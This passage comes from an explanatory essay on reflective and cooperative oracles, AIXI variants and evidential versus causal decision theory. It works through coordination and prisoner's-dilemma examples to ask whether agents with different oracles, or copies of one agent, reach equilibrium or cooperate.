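If agent 1 consults the "high" oracle and agent 2 the "low" oracle, their choices never match and both get nothing. Each oracle answers correctly about the programs that consult it. But agent 1's query wrongly describes agent 2 as using agent 1's oracle, and agent 2's query wrongly describes agent 1 as using agent 2's. The table gives the expected payoff, which is the same for both agents.

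| | Agent 2: "high" oracle | Agent 2: "low" oracle | Agent 2: "mixed" oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: "high" oracle** | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Agent 1: "low" oracle** | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Agent 1: "mixed" oracle** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agents do not need to share an oracle in a one-round game with a single equilibrium. Every reflective oracle makes them play an equilibrium, so when only one exists, all oracles must give the same reply probabilities. Two agents with different oracles still play heads and tails with equal probability in matching pennies and both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

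Learning agents with different oracles face a problem besides choosing an equilibrium, because one agent's hypothesis class may not contain the other's policy. Agent 1's class contains the policies that programs with agent 1's oracle can carry out. Agent 2's policy may depend on how a different oracle completes programs that never halt, and no theorem shows that agent 1's class contains that policy.

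If every program could call both oracles, each oracle would have to answer questions about programs that call the other. Wyeth and colleagues met this problem when they considered giving each agent its own oracle because the agents had different sets of actions, and they used a single typed oracle instead. Any set of oracles that answers such questions consistently works like one shared oracle, so the agents would still have to agree on it.

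Agent 1 may still learn well if agent 2's policy is computable, such as "always choose low", because computable policies are in the class of every reflective oracle. But if both agents are learning, agent 1 might switch to low just as agent 2 switches to high.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that a Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class lacks the true environment will, by dominance, still predict almost as well as any hypothesis in the class. But its beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match the actual frequencies, and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. The existing theorems therefore do not establish whether agents with different oracles reach an equilibrium.

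### Who might share an oracle

Wyeth and colleagues consider whether reflective oracles could describe people. People should expect others to have roughly as much computing power as they do. Because that power is limited, any chain of reasoning about what the other person thinks must stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops, but it is hard to see why two strangers should stop at the same point.

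The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself. Self-AIXI doesn't need other agents to share its oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues expect it to converge even in an environment that uses no oracle. This answers the objection for environments that are ordinary programs, but not for two Self-AIXIs with different oracles, since each may fall outside the other's hypothesis class.

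More speculatively, Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture, or subagents within one mind, might share an oracle. A culture settles some coordination problems in advance, such as which side of the road to drive on, but a reflective oracle would have to settle all of them, including those nobody has yet encountered.

Demski and Garrabrant regard reflective oracles as a very general solution to the grain of truth problem, but write that the resulting agents still have several major limitations. The one they describe is that the agents need unlimited processing power and so know every consequence of their beliefs. For example, a program that searches every possible game of chess eventually halts, so an agent that knew the rules could learn from one oracle query whether White can force a win. Real agents have to act before they can settle such questions, and logical induction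 addresses that situation.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that whatever makes a model impossible to run may also make it too unlike the agents it is supposed to explain. They don't reject a theory merely because nobody can run it.

The existence of limit-computable oracles partly answers both objections. Such oracles can be approximated in principle, and separate agents can arrive at the same one. If two agents list the queries and try the candidates in the same order, they will converge to the same oracle without communicating, so they need to share only a finite search program instead of infinitely many replies. But if one has searched for longer, their current replies may differ, and neither can tell whether its own are final. An agent with limited time therefore doesn't know how far to trust its current answers.

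The search also doesn't depend on which equilibrium is better. Suppose the two queries from the coordination game come first in the list. If the search tries larger values first, it settles on 1 for both queries and the agents choose high. If it tries smaller values first, they choose low. Labeling low, rather than high, as action 1 would reverse these results.

### Cooperative oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed choosing among reflective oracles by how well the agents do. Garrabrant developed the idea with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Roughly, a cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle whose results are Pareto-optimal for the programs involved in each game, meaning that no other consistent result is better for one program without being worse for another. With such an oracle, both agents in the coordination game choose high.

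A cooperative oracle must answer truthfully, and the programs follow their code, so the oracle can only select among results that are already consistent. Agents that choose best responses therefore still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only consistent result.

Garrabrant's example uses programs that cooperate with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any shared probability $p$ is then consistent. With the earlier payoffs, each agent expects

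$$3p^2+5p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+3p-p^2 .$$

This rises from 1 at $p=0$ to 3 at $p=1$, so a cooperative oracle selects full cooperation. But the result is fragile. If one program is instead written to cooperate with a probability 0.01 lower than the other's, or 0 if that would be negative, the only consistent probability is 0 for both, so both always defect.

Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't work if it counts the preferences of every program. For each program there is another with the opposite reward function, so any change that helps the first hurts the second, and every oracle is Pareto-optimal. A later post in the series, *Cooperative Oracles*, adds a third agent to the prisoner's dilemma. This agent makes no choices, but its preferences are so opposed to the other two agents' that every outcome becomes Pareto-optimal.

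The remedy is to consider which programs depend on which. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about the other, directly or through a chain of other programs. Only the programs that an agent depends on can block an improvement for that agent. The two prisoners never query the oracle about the third agent, so its preferences don't prevent the oracle from selecting cooperation.

Garrabrant calls this notion of dependence clunky, because it is based on which queries a program makes instead of how much the answers matter. Suppose the third agent must give one of the prisoners a bonus of a ten-billionth of a point. Both prisoners' rewards now depend on its choice, so its preferences can block cooperation again, even though the agent has almost no influence on the game.

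Another problem is that an infinite chain of dependence may have no result that is optimal for every agent in it. *Cooperative Oracles* therefore also accepts limits of optimal results. This weaker standard isn't necessary for games between finitely many agents that depend only on each other.

A satisfactory definition can still leave several outcomes to choose from. In an example from *Cooperative Oracles*, one agent always cooperates, while the other accepts any outcome in which it cooperates no more often than its partner. If the second agent cooperates with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $5-2p$ and its partner's is $3p$. Raising $p$ helps the partner but hurts the second agent, so every value of $p$ is Pareto-optimal.

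Garrabrant hoped to study bargaining this way, with each agent specifying what it considers fair and the oracle finding a consistent result. He wanted to formalise Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea for dealing with agents that have different views of fairness without being exploited by them.

For example, suppose one agent proposes how to divide 100 coins, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The responder considers 50 coins fair and accepts a lower offer of $x$ coins with probability $50/(100-x)$. The proposer keeps $100-x$ coins if the responder accepts, so it expects 50 coins however little it offers and gains nothing by offering less. If the proposer sincerely considers 40 coins fair and offers that, the responder accepts with probability 5/6. The proposer then expects 50 coins and the responder about 33, whereas both would get nothing if the responder rejected every offer below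 50. How an agent should decide what is fair remained an open problem.

A cooperative oracle would also make the sharing assumption easier to satisfy in some games. Two agents could each pick a cooperative oracle separately and still both choose high in the coordination game, because it has only one Pareto-optimal equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, each agent's preferred meeting place gives a different Pareto-optimal equilibrium, so agents with separate oracles might go to different places.

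The project remains unfinished. Garrabrant stopped writing the series because a coauthor was preparing a formal paper. When a reader later asked about the paper, he said he did not intend to return to the subject and pointed to Diffractor's work on it.

Two other posts extend parts of the theory. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* explains that the original results were about the agents' strategies, while results about reflective oracles are usually about the oracles, and it reports extending the existence proof to oracles. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a game, based on earlier work at MIRI. Neither post explains how agents that start out not knowing each other's policies would come to use a cooperative oracle.

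### What depends on the choice of oracle

Different oracles also give agents different hypothesis classes, because two oracles can complete the same non-halting program in different ways. One oracle could make the program always output 0. Another could make it output a list of which ordinary programs halt, something no ordinary program can compute. That list would be in the second oracle's class but not necessarily in the first's.

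Wyeth and colleagues leave open how central or unique reflective oracles are among solutions to the grain of truth problem. The reflective universal inductor can also yield large solutions, so reflective oracles are not the only known construction. It is unclear whether other large classes must resemble the reflective class.

The other open question is whether any uncomputable distribution belongs to the class of every reflective oracle. The uncomputable mixture in each class depends on the oracle, so it need not belong to the other classes. All reflective oracles give the same probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, in uneven matching pennies, but an ordinary program can calculate those too. If only computable distributions belong to every class, agents that don't know each other's oracles can be sure of sharing only computable hypotheses, all of which were already in AIXI's original class.

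## Whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the others

Agents that choose best responses defect in the prisoner's dilemma even with a cooperative oracle, because each treats the other's action as fixed. An agent could instead treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it should, and variants of AIXI make the question precise.

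### Why reflective AIXI defects against its copy

Suppose reflective AIXI plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and knows both the rules and the fact that its opponent is a copy. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the copy cooperating. The agents choose at the same time, so $p$ is the same whichever action the agent considers. It expects $3p$ from cooperating and

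$$5p+(1-p)=1+4p$$

from defecting. Defecting is better by $1+p$, whatever $p$ is. Knowing that the opponent is a copy only tells the agent that $p$ is 0, because the copy does the same calculation. The agents predict each other perfectly and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both cooperated.

Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that doesn't know the rules can learn to cooperate if it starts out confident enough that its environment copies its actions, but such an agent is wrong about the rules.

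### When a choice is strong enough evidence

The embedded Bayesian agent can cooperate without that mistake, because it updates on its own action before predicting the other's. Suppose it believes that the other will match its action with probability $r$, whichever action it takes. Cooperating is then worth $3r$ and defecting is worth

$$5(1-r)+r=5-4r ,$$

so it cooperates when $r$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

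| Probability of a match | Cooperate | Defect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | defect |
| 0.68 | 2.04 | 2.28 | defect |
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 1.80 | cooperate |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | cooperate |

The value 0.68 comes from the earlier example of two agents that are either both bold or both cautious. With these payoffs, their common origin is not enough to make them cooperate.

Cooperating is worth more than defecting only if the agent's choice makes a large difference to its forecast of what the other will do. If the other cooperates with probability 0.95 when the agent cooperates and 0.5 when the agent defects, cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting is worth 3, so a high chance of returned cooperation is not enough.

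An agent can reach 5/7 by giving enough probability to facing a copy of itself. Suppose it gives probability $q$ to an exact copy that always matches its choice, and $1-q$ to a stranger that is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Then $r=q+(1-q)/2$, which is above 5/7 when $q$ is above 3/7.

### How agents can discover that they are alike

Meulemans and colleagues work through a case in which two identical agents start out unsure whether they are identical. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. The payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, while the other's cooperation raises it by 2. An agent should therefore cooperate if it assigns a probability above 1/2 to the other being a copy.

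Each agent starts with probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and $1-\alpha$ that the other's policy is a separate draw from the same pool of deterministic policies. Copies always match, while separately drawn policies match only by coincidence. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k},$$

where $m_k$ is the share of the pool that would have defected in all $k$ rounds.

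Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, a tenth of the pool always defects, and half of the remaining defectors switch to cooperation in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of the pool still defecting | Probability of a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

Because both agents have defected in the same rounds, each considers it more likely that the other is a copy of itself. They therefore cooperate from round four onwards, and every further match makes a copy more probable. If an agent is wrong about this, it loses only 1 point in the first round where their moves differ, since that mismatch refutes the hypothesis.

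If $\alpha$ were 0.05, the probability of a copy would never rise above 0.34 and the agents would defect forever. The threshold for $\alpha$ in this pool is 1/11. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria under the paper's definitions.

The answer therefore depends on $\alpha$. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses makes $\alpha$ large. They prove that, under a Solomonoff prior, some pairs of policy and environment are linked as strongly as one likes, but they don't prove that $\alpha$ passes the threshold for any particular agent. As explained earlier, the many possible strangers may together have as much weight as the single copy.

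The paper's results on cooperation are thus fairly narrow. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for agents with suitable beliefs, and identical impatient agents reach it if $\alpha$ is high enough. The convergence theorem for agents with a universal prior guarantees only an equilibrium given their beliefs, in which everybody may defect.

### The causal objection

The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues trace to Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, recommends the action with the best effects. Its defenders hold that the agent's choice cannot affect what the copy independently decides, and that defecting earns more whatever the copy does. On this view, cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate but does not cause it to.

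The embedded agent could accept this objection without changing any of its beliefs. If cooperating replaces bidding in the bold-or-cautious example, an agent that treats its action as an outside intervention would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Both rules use the same hypothesis class and oracle, so solving the grain of truth problem does not determine which rule the agent should use.

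Evidential reasoning has defenders too. Arif Ahmed has constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads an agent to choose inconsistently over time. Wolfgang Spohn argues that his "dependency equilibria", which inspired the new equilibrium concepts, describe how people behave and are also rational.

Learning can also undermine cooperation between embedded agents, because an agent's action is evidence about the other's only while the agent is unsure which universe it is in. Suppose both copies try to cooperate, but each independently defects by mistake in 5 per cent of rounds. If their prior contains the true universe, the convergence theorem implies that they learn the correct forecast after either action, because both actions keep occurring. Each then expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.95, even when it defects itself. At the original payoffs, cooperating is worth 2.85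 and defecting 4.8, so agents that care only about the current round would stop trying to cooperate.

Deliberate exploration has the same effect as a slip if the copies explore independently. This is awkward for Meulemans and colleagues, who recommend more active exploration to correct false beliefs about untried actions. A defender could reply that the agent should condition on its decision instead of its action, since a slip is no evidence about the copy's decision. But the agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe has a history that records its actions and not its decisions.

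### Beliefs about an action the agent will not take

If the copies never act by mistake, an agent that is certain it will cooperate assigns probability 0 to its own defection. The probability of the other copy's action given that defection is then undefined (0/0), so the agent cannot compare defecting with cooperating.

The "grain of uncertainty" condition described earlier rules out such certainty. To describe agents that have become certain, Meulemans and colleagues take a sequence of beliefs in which the probability of defection shrinks to zero, and use the limit of the conditional probabilities. But different sequences lead to the same certainty and different limits. Let the probability of mutual cooperation be $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ tending to zero:

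| Where the remaining $\varepsilon$ goes | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 3 |
| Half to both defecting, half to the agent defecting alone | 3 | 3 |
| The agent defects alone | 5 | 3 |

All three agents expect mutual cooperation with certainty in the limit. Cooperation is clearly best for one of them and clearly worst for another, and nothing they observe while cooperating can show which of them is right about defection.

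In the example with $\alpha$, the answer comes from the prior, because copies would also match in the unlikely universes where they defect. In the definition of an embedded equilibrium, it comes from a distribution that somebody outside the game provides. Both replace the Nash equilibrium's assumption of fixed policies with an assumption about how the agents are related.

### Joint AIXI and the echo environment

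The simplest way to let AIXI learn from its own actions is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. People had long assumed that this fails, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines how. Its "joint AIXI" plans optimally using the percept probabilities from a universal mixture $\xi_U$ over joint sequences. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's actions well, so the agent's choices affect its forecasts, as in evidential decision theory.

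Joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn an environment that echoes each action, returning 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given, and its mixture dominates this environment. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct echo falls short of 1 by more than some fixed amount infinitely often. The probability of the whole sequence of echoes then tends to zero. For example, if the mixture gave the correct echo a probability of at most 0.9 in a hundred rounds, the product would already be below 0.00003. Joint AIXI's percept predictions therefore do not dominate those of ordinary AIXI.

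Such a sequence of actions cannot be computable, because if it were, the hypothesis class would include the sequence together with its echoes. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's actions, like AIXI's, come from outside its hypothesis class.

The failure comes from the probability that semimeasures lose. Suppose the mixture gives 0.60 to the correct echo, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.39 to no further output. Dividing by 0.61, the total for the two echoes, raises the correct echo to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after this normalisation, the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but leave the question open.

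Nobody knows whether joint AIXI ever chooses the harmful actions. The theorem is about its predictor under adversarial actions, so it doesn't show that the agent behaves badly in any reasonable environment. It also doesn't cover games, so it doesn't show whether two joint AIXIs would cooperate.

Wyeth and Hutter briefly mention a compromise, which is to take the environment part of every joint hypothesis and update its weight only on how well it predicted percepts. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's percept predictions. They describe this approach as giving some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning while judging both by the causal standard.

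### Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective oracles as a neat solution to these problems. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, a forum post from July 2025, Wyeth develops the idea into a proposal called "AEDT w.r.t. rOSI", which stands for action-evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction. Wyeth also calls the agent self-reflective AIXI.

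Its mixture $\xi$ covers the joint sequences of actions and percepts that programs with a reflective oracle can generate. After a history $h$, the agent chooses

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,a\Big].$$

It conditions on its current action and uses $\xi$ to predict everything afterwards, including its own later actions. Joint AIXI instead plans its later actions as if it were sure to control them.

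Wyeth claims that this design avoids several failures:

- **Its own behaviour is learnable.** A program with the oracle can carry out the agent's policy, so that policy is within reach of its hypotheses. If the environment is too, the usual convergence theorems apply.
- **It can learn that something interferes with its actions.** Imagine a robot that cleans up a nuclear site. Cleaning a certain room properly earns 1, but radiation there makes the robot knock things over half the time and earn 0. Staying outside earns 0.6. AIXI keeps going in, because it plans to behave properly each time. Self-reflective AIXI learns to expect 0.5 from going in, so it stays outside.
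- **It never divides by zero.** The mixture gives positive probability to every finite history. An agent that read its own source code could still drive the probability of some actions very close to zero, and Wyeth leaves open what would happen then.

The protection against interference fails if something always swaps two actions, because the agent selects the action it wants carried out and gets the other one. An earlier variant by Wyeth and Hutter, "hardened AIXI", handles such swaps by recalculating at every step which actions it had meant to take. Wyeth thinks the new agent's answer is still fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants if it has control.

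Wyeth also argues that with a reflective oracle, it matters surprisingly little whether the agent has one joint mixture or, like Self-AIXI, separate mixtures for its policy and its environment. The two approaches give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. That factor matters little over a long life, but it can decide the action in a one-shot game. For example, a belief that gives 0.4 to each matching pair of actions and 0.1 to each mismatched pair implies $r=0.8$, so the agent cooperates. A belief that gives all four pairs 0.25 implies $r=0.5$, so the agent defects, even though the two beliefs' probabilities for any given pair differ by at most a factor of 2.5.

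Wyeth expects evidence from the agent's own actions to affect how it plays against copies of itself, and suggests that such games probably require a specially chosen cooperative oracle. He says he has not studied this yet, so the proposal contains no result about the prisoner's dilemma.

### What would settle the matter

Some open questions are mathematical. Wyeth tests theories of embedded agency by asking whether the agent comes to act like AIXI when it really is separate from its environment. His post offered a theorem of this kind, which says that an agent performs nearly optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own decision rule. In a later note he calls the theorem broken, because the agent may underestimate actions it would not normally take. He thinks cooperative oracles might allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Joint AIXI has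 not passed the test either. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues do pass a comparable check. If their beliefs about themselves and others are independent, Kalai and Lehrer's results on Nash equilibrium follow.

The case for cooperation still lacks a proof that copies with a Solomonoff prior become sure enough of their similarity to cooperate, for every universal machine or at least for a natural choice of one. A proof that they often don't would undermine the claim that simplicity favours cooperation.

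Neither result would persuade a causal decision theorist to cooperate, since they can accept all the probabilities and still defect. They would change their mind only if shown that the other agent's action causally depends on their own, for example because the other agent sees their action first and copies it. Cooperating would then cause the other agent to cooperate, so causal and evidential decision theory would both recommend it.

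When copies choose at the same time, replacing a defecting program with a cooperating one in both agents raises each payoff from 1 to 3. Changing only one cooperating agent's action raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Both sides accept these results but disagree about which comparison an agent should make when it chooses. Meulemans and colleagues accept that any equilibrium concept has to assume something about what the others do when one agent deviates.

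The theories agree on what a designer should do when writing the program that both copies will run, because writing it causes both actions. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend building agents that cooperate with their copies, and still hold that each agent gives up 2 points by cooperating.
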